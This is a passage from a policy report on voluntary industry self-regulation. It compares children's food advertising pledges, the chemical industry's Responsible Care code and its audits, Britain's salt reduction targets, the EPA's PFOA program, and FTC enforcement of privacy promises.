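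Children aged 6 to 11 saw 3,115 food ads outside children's programs in 2013 and 994 in 2022, a fall of 68%. Members' ads on these other programs fell by 72%. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that companies moved their ads from children's programs to family programs. Other programs' share grew because ads on children's programs fell even faster. The threshold left a large gap in television coverage, but there is no sign that companies increased their advertising on the programs it did not cover.

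Another gap is that an ad for an approved product can also promote unlisted products with the same brand name. Original Lucky Charms and cheddar Goldfish crackers were on the 2017 list, but Lucky Charms Honey Clovers and parmesan Goldfish were not. Muth and colleagues identified 818 close substitutes from the same manufacturers, compared with 696 listed products, and shoppers could not tell from the packaging which products were listed.

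The pledge has covered 12-year-olds since January 2023, but it does not cover teenagers. According to the Working Group, food companies spent $1.05 billion on marketing to teenagers in 2006, compared with $1.23 billion on marketing to younger children. The federal guidelines might not have closed this gap in coverage, because the FTC had suggested limiting the final recommendations for teenagers, possibly to marketing in schools and on social media.

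Online marketing provides the best evidence that companies moved some of their marketing to other media instead of cutting it. The FTC found that companies spent 19.5% less on marketing food to young people in 2009 than in 2006, mostly because they cut television advertising. But spending on online, mobile and viral marketing rose by 50%, according to Next TV's *FTC Urges Media to Do More on Food Marketing*. *Food marketing expenditures aimed at youth* (2013) attributes 38.7% of the overall decline to fast-food restaurants spending less on the toys in children's meals and giving away fewer of them, so not all of the decline came from restraint.

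Recent studies show that children now see a lot of food marketing online. In the YouTube study FoodNavigator describes, about three-quarters of children saw branded food, often in videos where influencers used the products. Only 17% of the brand appearances in video thumbnails counted as ads. *US Children Bombarded By Online Junk Food Marketing* (Thompson, 2026) summarizes another study, which estimated that American children and teenagers see nearly 4,000 digital food marketing messages a year, 92% of them for unhealthy products.

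That is about the number of television ads children saw in 2013, although the estimate includes teenagers. But the study is reportedly the first in the US to cover several digital platforms (Zimmerman, 2026, *TikTok and YouTube fuel rise in junk food advertising to kids*), so there is no earlier estimate to compare it with. To show that advertising moved from television to digital media, researchers would need to track the same companies' spending on both over time. Companies also have no control over unpaid influencers who promote their products because they like them.

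### How the industry and its critics read the record

*Food Advertising to Children Has Changed. Good Policy Requires Recognizing That*, by BBB National Programs, attributes the decline in advertising to companies' choices, not to regulation or to children watching less television. It uses this record to argue against the advertising ban in the 2026 Senate bill. Public-health researchers such as Powell and colleagues reply that most food advertised to children is still unhealthy and that the government should set the rules.

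The industry is right that members cut their advertising more than other companies did, and that the products they advertise on children's programs have improved. But it is wrong to dismiss the fall in viewing as an explanation for the drop in ads, because older children also saw 94.5% fewer ads on children's programs from non-members, which had made no pledge. The critics are right that the pledge does not cover most of the food advertising children see. Their claim that self-regulation had not improved the food advertised to children was correct up to 2013, but it is out of date for members' ads on children's programs. Neither side can show what the federal guidelines would have achieved, since companies would have been free to ignore them.

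The pledge may have lasted partly because, as children left traditional television, companies had less to gain by resuming the advertising they had given up. In 2019, six of the Initiative's 18 members had promised not to advertise to children at all. By early 2026, according to BBB National Programs, about 80% of members no longer advertised in media directed mainly at children. Some companies had also changed their recipes, and those that kept their customers had little reason to change them back. Reat and colleagues report that many children's cereals once contained 15 grams of sugar or more per serving and now generally contain 10 grams or less.

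## The chemical industry's code and what outside auditors changed

Researchers could check the food industry's pledge by recording television commercials, but it is harder to check how safely a chemical company runs its plants because most of the evidence is inside the plants. The US chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, began in 1989, and for about 15 years members mostly judged their own compliance. From 2005 their trade association required third-party certification, in which an outside auditor checks that a member meets the program's requirements. The code offers a rare test of whether outside auditors make a voluntary pledge work better, because economists have compared members with non-members before and after this change.

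### What the code required

The share of Americans with a favorable view of chemical makers fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to polls cited by King and Lenox (2000) in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The Bhopal disaster, which killed thousands of people, hurt the whole industry's reputation because most people did not distinguish one chemical maker from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

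The companies also wanted to avoid new laws. Givel, cited in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, read the trade association's once-confidential documents and concluded that the code was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the code a condition of membership. The code had ten guiding principles and more than 100 practices, grouped into six sets. The sets covered emergencies and community relations, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and how customers use chemicals.

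Most of the practices were procedures. The pollution code required members to keep reducing their waste and releases but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

### From self-assessment to outside audits

Each year a member rated its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, members at first had no deadline for adopting the practices, and only a consultant who compiled the results knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the association gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt all the practices and began telling a committee of its board which companies were lagging. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them.

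From the mid-1990s, members could also volunteer for an outside review. A team of chemical industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, interviewed staff and walked around the plant. The team checked, for example, that the company had a plan for chemical accidents during transport, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

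The association announced in 2002 that it would make outside certification mandatory. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the process. Accredited auditing firms visit a member's headquarters and some of its plants to check that the company has a management system, meaning a set of procedures for setting goals, pursuing them, measuring progress and correcting mistakes. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and must renew their certification every three years. They can choose a version that also meets ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems.

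### Why dirty firms joined

King and Lenox studied the code's early years using TRI data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

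Firms whose plants polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the code. So were firms in the dirtier branches of the industry, larger firms, and firms with well-known names.

Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that a program attracts poor performers because they gain the most from belonging. In an invented example, dues and paperwork cost each member $1 million a year. A clean firm, which seldom faces lawsuits or protests, gains only $500,000 from the code's reputation, while a dirty firm gains $3 million, so only the dirty firm joins. If auditors could make the dirty firm spend another $4 million on cleanup, it would lose money by joining. Auditing could therefore improve a program's membership without changing conduct at any plant.

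Dirty firms can have better reasons to join, since they have the most to learn from other members and the code gave them workshops and contacts. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully.

Firms that joined or left Responsible Care between 1991 and 1996 resembled the existing members, so there is no sign that its membership got worse over time. In Climate Challenge, by contrast, the late joiners were the ones that did little.

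### Pollution and accidents before the audits

King and Lenox found no evidence that members reduced their pollution faster than non-members. In their simpler statistical models, members improved more slowly. In models that compared each firm or plant with its own record in other years, the difference was not statistically significant.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that the second kind of model depends on the few plants that entered or left the code. They also distrust the TRI's figures on changes in output, which King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form.

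King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. Members improved at about the same pace in both periods, while the rest of the industry sped up. They suggest that non-members may have sped up because the code turned critics' attention to them. Over the whole period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report large cuts that it would probably have made anyway.

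Because dirty firms were more likely to join, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used an instrumental-variable method that predicted a company's membership partly from conditions at its other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make joining cheaper for Dow, since it would have to clean up that plant anyway. But that pressure would not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

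The published version of their study (2013) covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel almost four years of reductions.

The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between plants owned by the same company. If Dow's engineers in New Jersey shared a better process with a plant in Louisiana, the estimate would be inaccurate. An earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, found that air pollution per employee increased by 7% to 9%, and only in some versions of the model. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore more secure than the size of the increase.

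The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favorable result on safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, and non-members' plants had 1.12. But after adjusting for the kind of firm that joined, they estimated that members would have had 4.31 without the code. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69%.

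This result is uncertain because it is only marginally significant and assumes that without the code, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members actually had. When the economists instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The code probably prevented accidents, but the number could be anywhere from modest to very large.

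Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between the safety and pollution results to financial incentives. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and companies can often prevent accidents if managers pay attention. The code encouraged that attention by requiring chief executives to sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often takes expensive new equipment, and a company saves little by cutting releases that no law restricts. Members seem to have taken the steps that benefited them anyway, and those steps should last longest when a regulatory threat fades.

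### Emissions and accidents after 2005

To test whether the audits helped, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They used difference-in-differences to compare members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification began. On average, certification had no discernible effect, and this held across various statistical models.

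The 2013 draft used data from 935 plants. When every plant's percentage change counts equally, air emissions fell by about 46% among members and 50% among non-members. Average emissions might suggest that members did better, since they fell by 37% at members' plants, from about 190,000 to 120,000 pounds a year, and by 18% at the others, from 98,000 to 80,000 pounds. But a few very large polluters dominate these averages.

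In the draft, members' performance relative to non-members was about a fifth better in 2009 and 2010 than in 2005. Certification may have needed time to work, since the first audits were not due until the end of 2007. But 2009 and 2010 were also years of recession and recovery, and members' output may have changed differently from non-members'.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, ran a similar test on 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms. They found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. This is consistent with the earlier accident study, because the code could have made plants safer before 2005 even if the audits added nothing. The test may also have missed a moderate benefit, because the whole sample would contain only about 130 accidents if they were as rare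 as in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data.

The emissions research also doesn't measure whether the audits changed which companies belong to the code. In the 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues dropped plants that joined or left the code, and they counted companies as members only if they had obtained certification. If the audits had driven some of the worst polluters to resign, those plants would be missing from the comparison, even though membership would have become a better guide to a company's conduct. Nobody has tested whether the audits reduced adverse selection, one of the main complaints about the code.

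### Why the audits may have added little

The auditors check a company's management system, not how much it pollutes. A plant with high emissions can pass if it has proper procedures for setting goals and reviewing them. In Nash's example from chemical distribution, an audit of a management system might confirm that a distributor has a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks, while an audit of performance would describe how workers actually unload them.

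By the time the audits began, the law already required much of what the code did. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. Checking that a company has legally required procedures will change little unless many companies were ignoring the law.

The auditors may also have had reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists ISO 14001 among the markets where a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Responsible Care audits probably work the same way, particularly those that also lead to an ISO 14001 certificate. Under this arrangement, an auditor who is too strict can lose the client to a competitor.

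Companies also seem to have faced little risk of expulsion for a bad audit. The association expelled nobody in the code's first decade, though Nash notes reports that some companies resigned under pressure to improve. Vidovic and colleagues wrote in 2013 that it had never expelled a member, but their source dates from 2000.

Audits of management systems sometimes succeed. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001 cut their pollution more than other plants, and a third that found no link between certification and lower emissions. Companies choose to apply for ISO 14001, whereas Responsible Care required every member to be audited. The favorable results may therefore partly reflect the kind of company that asks for an audit.

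### An experiment with auditors' pay

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. A court-ordered system there required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its license for filing false reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that auditors were skipping some measurements.

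Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose half of the plants for four changes:

- Plants no longer picked their auditors, who were instead assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning.
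- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit, and a suspicious number were just below the limit. Such false readings were 80% less common under the new system. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, where their incentives were different.

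The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The audits were also required by law, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, which a trade association cannot do. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution, whereas Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems. Making Responsible Care's auditors just as independent would have produced more honest reports on those systems, but a company with good paperwork and high emissions could still have passed.

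### Associations that expelled members

Expulsion is usually the strongest penalty a trade association can impose, because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish each other. But an association that expels members also loses their dues.

Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programs, using data on more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms tended to join another. In Lenox's summary, the programs that avoided adverse selection had expelled members for breaking the rules, and the less successful ones had not. He presents expulsion as a likely but unproven explanation. Four programs are too few to rule out other explanations, and an association whose members are already mostly clean may find it easier to expel the exceptions.

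The chemical distributors' association, whose members store chemicals and deliver them for the manufacturers, started its own code in 1991. Nash reports that it suspended several members for missing the deadline for their first self-assessment, in 1992. In 1995 it expelled three for refusing to have an outside firm check their policies. After it voted in 1998 to require on-site audits, it expelled nine more for refusing them. It did not publish their names.

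All of these companies lost their membership for avoiding a check, not for polluting or causing accidents. The penalty still matters, because auditors can learn nothing about a company that declines an audit. But it shows less about an association's resolve than expelling a company that took part and failed. By April 2000 auditors had completed more than 120 of the on-site reviews, and only three companies had needed a second one.

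The distributors accepted strict rules for a commercial reason. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check how their distributors handled chemicals, and a study of 16 mid-sized members found that all of them had begun auditing the companies that carried their products. Distributors, tired of separate inspections by every supplier, preferred a single audit that all suppliers would accept. The pressure came from companies they needed to do business with, so it did not depend on lawmakers' interest.

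Some manufacturers wanted more than an audit of management systems, so the distributors' association created a second kind of review, which describes what happens at a site. A group of 18 manufacturers pays for these reviews and uses them to decide which distributors to work with. This resembles the Gujarat arrangement, because the audited company does not pay and can lose business over a bad report. When Nash wrote, nobody had measured whether the distributors' code reduced accidents or pollution.

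The evidence favors audits that measure results, use auditors whose income does not depend on pleasing the company, and carry a real penalty for failing. Responsible Care's audits did not measure results and probably lacked the other two features. Their poor performance is therefore a reason to doubt certification of management systems under a code that expels nobody, but not outside auditing in general.

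### A threat with no clear end

Responsible Care provides better evidence about how to design a pledge than about how pledges weaken when the threat of regulation fades, because no clear date marks the end of that threat. Much of what the industry had feared after Bhopal became law. The share of the code's activities covered by law rose from 13% to 75%, and for those activities binding rules replaced the threat.

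The code's effect on pollution also had little room to weaken, since members did no better than non-members even in the early 1990s, when memories of Bhopal were fresh. The accident results are more promising, but they are averaged over 1988 to 2001 and do not show whether the benefit grew or shrank.

Checks on members became stricter over the same period, and most of the known reasons were not new threats of regulation. Vidovic and colleagues report that by 2002 the program was losing support and companies had begun to distance themselves from it, because the law had caught up with the code, which left them little room to stand out. In 1999 Ford and General Motors had told their direct suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification, which gave chemical makers a commercial reason to accept audits. Critics may have helped too. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry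 Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program.

The industry still uses the code to make its case to lawmakers. In testimony to a House committee, Bertrand, a director at the association, cited Responsible Care as proof of members' commitment to health and safety. The association would have less reason to make that argument if it thought lawmakers could no longer hurt its members.

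The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that the council's members have reduced their greenhouse gas intensity by 14% and their emissions of hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) had shown a 2% increase in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, and noted that 14% more facilities were reporting them.

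The two sets of figures are hard to compare. The 2024 fact sheet gave a 45% cut in sulfur oxide "emissions", while the 2025 figure is a 39% cut in "emissions intensity". Intensity normally means emissions per unit of output, so it can fall while total emissions rise if output grows. The association did not explain whether it had changed the calculation or only the label.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that members' rate of recordable injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26% since 2017, and that members are three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole. The comparison with the industry does not adjust for self-selection, such as differences in company size or type of work.

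## What public measures and legal hooks added

The American Chemistry Council decides which figures to publish about its members and how to calculate them. A public metric takes that choice away from the industry, because it is defined in advance and outsiders can use it to check whether firms are keeping a pledge. Britain tried this with salt in food. From 2003 a government agency set numerical targets for companies and measured how much salt people ate. Because the measurements continued after ministers gave the industry a much larger say in 2011, Britain offers the closest thing to a direct test of whether a pledge weakens when the pressure behind it eases.

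### How the salt program worked

The Food Standards Agency wanted to cut average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*, the agency published targets for 85 types of food in 2006 and tracked the salt in products through a databank. The targets were voluntary, but ministers repeatedly threatened to make them mandatory if companies did not cooperate.

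The agency measured intake from urine, since people excrete about 93% of the sodium they eat. Volunteers collected all their urine for 24 hours and took tablets containing a marker chemical. If the laboratory recovered less than 70% of the marker, it rejected the sample as incomplete.

The Public Health Responsibility Deal replaced this arrangement in 2011. Companies signed pledges and sent yearly progress reports to the Department of Health, though some reports contained no figures. The industry kept the agency's existing targets for 2012 and was supposed to set its own after that, but the government still published another set in 2014.

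### Salt intake before and after 2011

Laverty and colleagues (2019) tested whether the handover slowed the fall in salt intake using an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the measurements before a change and another to those after it. In a hypothetical example, average intake falls from 9 grams a day to 8 over five years, or by 0.2 grams a year. At that rate, it would reach 7.4 grams after three more years. If measured intake is 7.7 grams instead, the fall has slowed to 0.1 grams a year.

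Before 2011, men's daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year and women's by 0.12. From 2011 to 2014, the yearly falls were 0.11 and 0.07 grams. Intake kept falling after the handover, but at a little over half the earlier rate. The handover may have had a larger effect than these figures show, because companies probably went ahead with some recipe changes they had planned under the old program.

The study has no comparison group, such as a similar country that kept its program unchanged, so it cannot separate the effect of the handover from the effects of other changes around the same time. For example, the agency's public awareness campaign ended in 2009. Companies may also have made the easiest cuts first. Tom Sanders, a nutrition scientist whose university had received industry funding, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake* that progress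 stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food.

The main analysis also relies on only five surveys. Two came after the change, one of them in the year the Deal began. The study found the slowdown highly significant, but its size is uncertain. The 95% range for men's yearly fall was 0.12 to 0.29 grams before 2011 and 0.06 to 0.15 grams afterwards.

Laverty and colleagues estimated that the slowdown had led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease by 2018, assuming that intake would otherwise have kept falling at a steady rate. When they assumed that the fall would have leveled off gradually, the estimate dropped to 6,100.

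### Disagreement about when the fall stopped

The official analysis gives a different history. Ashford, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *National Diet and Nutrition Survey*, found a statistically significant drop between 2005/06 and 2008/09, and no clear trend over the next ten years. These are the results from the larger surveys:

| Survey | Adults with usable samples | Typical salt intake (grams a day) |
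|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 445 | 8.1 |
| 2008/09 | 688 | 7.5 |
| 2011/12 | 725 | 7.7 |
| 2014 | 689 | 7.2 |
| 2018/19 | 596 | 7.5 |

(The figures are geometric means, which give less weight to unusually high readings.)

On these numbers, intake had stopped falling by 2011, when the Food Standards Agency's program was still in place or had just ended. Intake then fell during the Deal's first three years, but the change was not statistically significant. The simple averages that Public Health England first reported follow a similar pattern, falling by 0.3 grams between 2005/06 and 2011 and by 0.5 grams between 2011 and 2014.

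Laverty and colleagues' estimate of the trend before the handover depends partly on an earlier survey, from 2000/01, that did not use marker tablets to check for missing urine. Missing urine would have made intake in 2000/01 look too low, so this flaw can't explain a steep early fall. Millett, Laverty and colleagues (2012), in *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England*, also found intake falling by 0.175 grams a year between 2003 and 2007. They used single urine samples, which are less reliable than full-day collections.

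A third analysis puts the turning point in 2014. Queen Mary University of London's *New research evaluates the UK's current salt reduction programme* reports that average salt intake fell from 9.38 grams in 2003 to 7.58 in 2014, then rose to 8.39 in 2018. The university blames the handover to industry for the lack of progress since 2014, but that handover happened three years earlier. Two of the researchers hold posts at Action on Salt, a group that campaigns for mandatory targets.

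All three analyses find that salt intake fell in the program's early years, and the two that extend beyond 2014 find no further fall. They differ on whether progress faltered before, during or after the handover. The British record is therefore good evidence that progress under a voluntary pledge can stall, but only moderate evidence that weaker government pressure caused the stall.

Intake is also an imperfect measure of what companies did, because people add salt at home. Using food diaries, Gressier, Sassi and Frost found in *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* (2021) that sodium intake fell by 16% between 2008/09 and 2016/17. Companies' changes to existing products accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in the sodium content of what people ate and drank. The diaries also showed that people consumed more table salt.

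The researchers accept that urine samples measure intake more reliably than diaries do. But if the diaries are roughly right, companies kept cutting salt during at least part of the Deal. The Deal may not have caused those cuts, however. Laverty and colleagues cite an independent evaluation which found that 46% of the industry's salt pledges involved changing recipes, but that the Deal had prompted none of these changes.

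### Why measuring salt intake was not enough

The urine surveys continued after 2011, so publishing a national measure was not enough to keep intake falling. One likely reason is that nobody can trace a change in the national average to a particular company. Suppose a company supplies 2% of the country's salt and abandons a planned cut of 10%. Average intake would be about 0.2% higher than if the company had made the cut, a difference of less than 0.02 grams a day.

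No survey could detect that. Ashford and colleagues designed the 2018/19 survey to detect a change of about 0.5 grams. Even the nationwide slowdown that Laverty and colleagues found, which averaged about 0.07 grams a year, would take about seven years to add up to 0.5 grams.

The Toxics Release Inventory publishes figures for each plant, which may have helped companies in the EPA's 33/50 program keep their lead long after the program ended.

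Britain began checking products more closely only in 2018. Until then, Just Food notes, the food industry had reported its own progress toward the salt targets. Public Health England's *New report shows mixed progress by food industry to reduce salt* announced the first independent assessment, which found that the industry had met just over half of its targets for 2017. The results came after the deadline, too late to help companies meet it.

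Public metrics can also lapse. Plants must report to the TRI every year by law, but the British salt surveys happen only when the government decides to run them. In January 2026 a health minister said that the next survey would start late that year and that its results would appear in 2029, ten years after the last samples, according to Parallel Parliament's *Food* (2026), a record of parliamentary questions. Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues (2026) still had to use diet data from 2018/19 in *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*. A newer diet survey covers 2019 to 2023, but Action on Salt notes that the survey's method changed too much for comparison with earlier years.

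The voluntary targets are still in place. The government says some products now contain up to 20% less salt, but without a new urine survey, outsiders cannot tell whether people are eating less salt.

Large food companies may soon have to publish a different metric, how much of what they sell is healthy. The government has promised to require this, according to Parallel Parliament. In September 2026, five leading manufacturers told the prime minister's office that they would start reporting it the following year, according to West (2026) in *Leading manufacturers commit to reporting on healthy food sales*. They made this voluntary pledge under the threat of a binding rule, which would also prevent them from quietly dropping it later.

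### Eight companies and one chemical

The EPA combined public reporting with stronger legal pressure in its program on PFOA, a chemical used to make nonstick coatings. PFOA stays in the environment and in people's blood for years, and it has harmed laboratory animals. The EPA's *Fact Sheet* says the agency launched the program in January 2006 because of these concerns. All eight companies it invited joined: Arkema, Asahi, Ciba, Clariant, Daikin, DuPont, 3M/Dyneon and Solvay Solexis.

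The companies promised to cut PFOA and related chemicals in factory emissions and products by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010, and to work toward eliminating them by 2015. Each company had to report its progress every year, and EPA's *2010/2015 PFOA Stewardship Program* published the reports with summary tables.

The companies moved at different speeds. An EPA statement carried by Thomasnet named only Daikin, DuPont, 3M/Dyneon and Solvay Solexis as having met the 2010 goal, though all eight told the agency they were on track for 2015. The EPA later reported that all eight had met the program's final goals. Most had switched to other chemicals, and some had left the business.

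The companies were under legal pressure from the beginning. In December 2005, a month before the program started, DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement with the EPA over charges that it had failed to report what it knew about PFOA's risks. It had also just settled a lawsuit by people living near its West Virginia plant over PFOA in their drinking water. More lawsuits followed, and in 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,500 of them.

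The EPA also took steps to keep companies from returning to PFOA. In January 2015 it proposed requiring anyone who wanted to resume making or importing these chemicals for discontinued uses to notify the agency first and wait for its review. It finalized the rule in 2020. A rule like this makes the companies' promise much harder to undo, but it places little burden on those that have kept it, so they have little reason to oppose it.

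The law probably contributed more than the public reports did. 3M, once the main US producer, announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, six years before the program began. Because the baseline year was also 2000, those cuts counted toward its target. The reports helped outsiders see which companies were behind in 2010, but no similar program without public reports exists for comparison.

Having only eight producers must also have helped, because each could see what the others were doing and none could stay out unnoticed. A program for thousands of food companies or websites would not have this advantage. But 33/50 was a large program and also produced lasting cuts, so a small membership is probably helpful but not essential.

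The program's numbers overstate its success because some of the problem was displaced. Production of PFOA grew in China as it declined in the United States, and some substitutes caused problems of their own. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, which researchers later found in a North Carolina river that supplies drinking water. Legal pressure also continued throughout the program, so the case cannot show what the companies would have done without that pressure.

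### When breaking a promise breaks the law

Some pledges become enforceable as soon as a company publishes them, because US law prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Toysmart, an online toy store, had promised never to share its customers' personal information. When the business failed in 2000, it put its customer list up for sale, and the FTC sued. The store's majority owner, a Disney subsidiary, eventually paid Toysmart to destroy the list. The legal hook worked even though a failing company has little reputation left to protect and no reason to fear future laws.

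The law also applies to organizations that certify other companies' promises. TRUSTe, a privacy seal program that outlasted most of its rivals, said it rechecked its members every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. The threat of a deception case evidently had not kept it from skipping checks for several years.

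The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

The main loophole is that a company can rewrite its promise before it changes its conduct. Deception law limits this only for customers who relied on the earlier version. Gateway Learning, the maker of the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had promised not to rent out its customers' information, but began doing so in 2003 and then changed its privacy policy. The FTC charged that Gateway could not apply the new policy to information it had already collected, and Gateway settled in 2004. It could still apply the weaker terms to new customers who had been told about them.

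Many pledges lack even this protection. A privacy promise covers information that customers have already handed over, but a promise to advertise less next year involves nothing of the kind. If the company withdraws it in time, there may be no false statement to punish. The threat of liability also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promised to "work toward" eliminating PFOA would be harder to sue than one that promised to eliminate it.

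A contract can close this loophole, but only while it is in force. Members of the Chicago Climate Exchange made binding commitments to cut emissions, but the exchange ended its trading program in 2010.

### Children's privacy programs with a law behind them

A statute can stop companies from weakening a pledge below what the law requires. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts how websites collect data from children under 13. It also allows industry groups to run their own compliance programs, called safe harbors. The FTC must approve each program, which has to protect children at least as well as the government's rule. A company that follows an approved program counts as complying with the rule.

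Children's safe harbor programs are only partly voluntary. A company can choose whether to join, but it still has to obey the rule if it leaves. Members of the Network Advertising Initiative, by contrast, could escape most of their obligations by leaving. The Initiative also added a class of members with weaker duties, which a children's safe harbor could not do without the FTC's approval.

The children's programs have also lasted longer than most of the general privacy programs from the same period. The FTC approved the first one in 2001, and it was still running more than 20 years later. Companies had a reason to stay even when Congress was not considering new privacy laws, because the existing law still applied to them.

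A law does not ensure that a program checks its members properly. In 2021, Aristotle International gave up its children's safe harbor program after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members well enough. The FTC then removed the program from its approved list, the first such removal. In 2025 the agency tightened its rule and required safe harbors to publish lists of their members.

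The comparison has the same weakness as the one with the US-EU Safe Harbor. Children's data is more politically sensitive than adults' data, so companies might have treated it more carefully even without a statute. The law clearly made it harder to leave these programs or weaken their protections, but the programs' survival does not show whether members also handled data better than similar companies outside them.

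### Inspections and promises to self-police

The best statistical evidence on how law affects voluntary promises comes from the EPA's Audit Policy. Since 1995, the policy has allowed much lower penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that had promised to police themselves followed through.

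Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings may seem contradictory, since inspections and threats both put pressure on plants.

These findings make more sense if companies make promises for different reasons than they keep them. A direct threat can lead a company to promise something just to placate the regulator, much like the "delaying" strategy in Glachant's model, in which a firm signs an agreement it plans to break. Inspections continue after the company signs, which makes it more likely that someone will notice if it does nothing. Short and Toffel themselves emphasize companies' sense of obligation, which they think explicit threats can undermine.

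Plants with poor compliance records broke their promises significantly more often than others. In a follow-up study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that plants improved their compliance and environmental performance after reporting their own violations, but the gain came from those with clean records.

They also found that regulators shifted inspections away from plants that had reported themselves. Innes and Sam found a similar reduction in scrutiny for companies in the 33/50 program. This seems to have been a reasonable use of inspectors' time for plants with clean records. But it could weaken a promise over time, because surveillance helps companies keep their promises, and those that make one are watched less.

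The studies suggest that existing laws can support a voluntary pledge without the threat of new ones, provided the government keeps enforcing them. The Clean Air Act was in force throughout, and the plants differed in how closely inspectors watched them, so the studies did not test what happens when lawmakers lose interest in a new law.

### A review of 161 voluntary schemes

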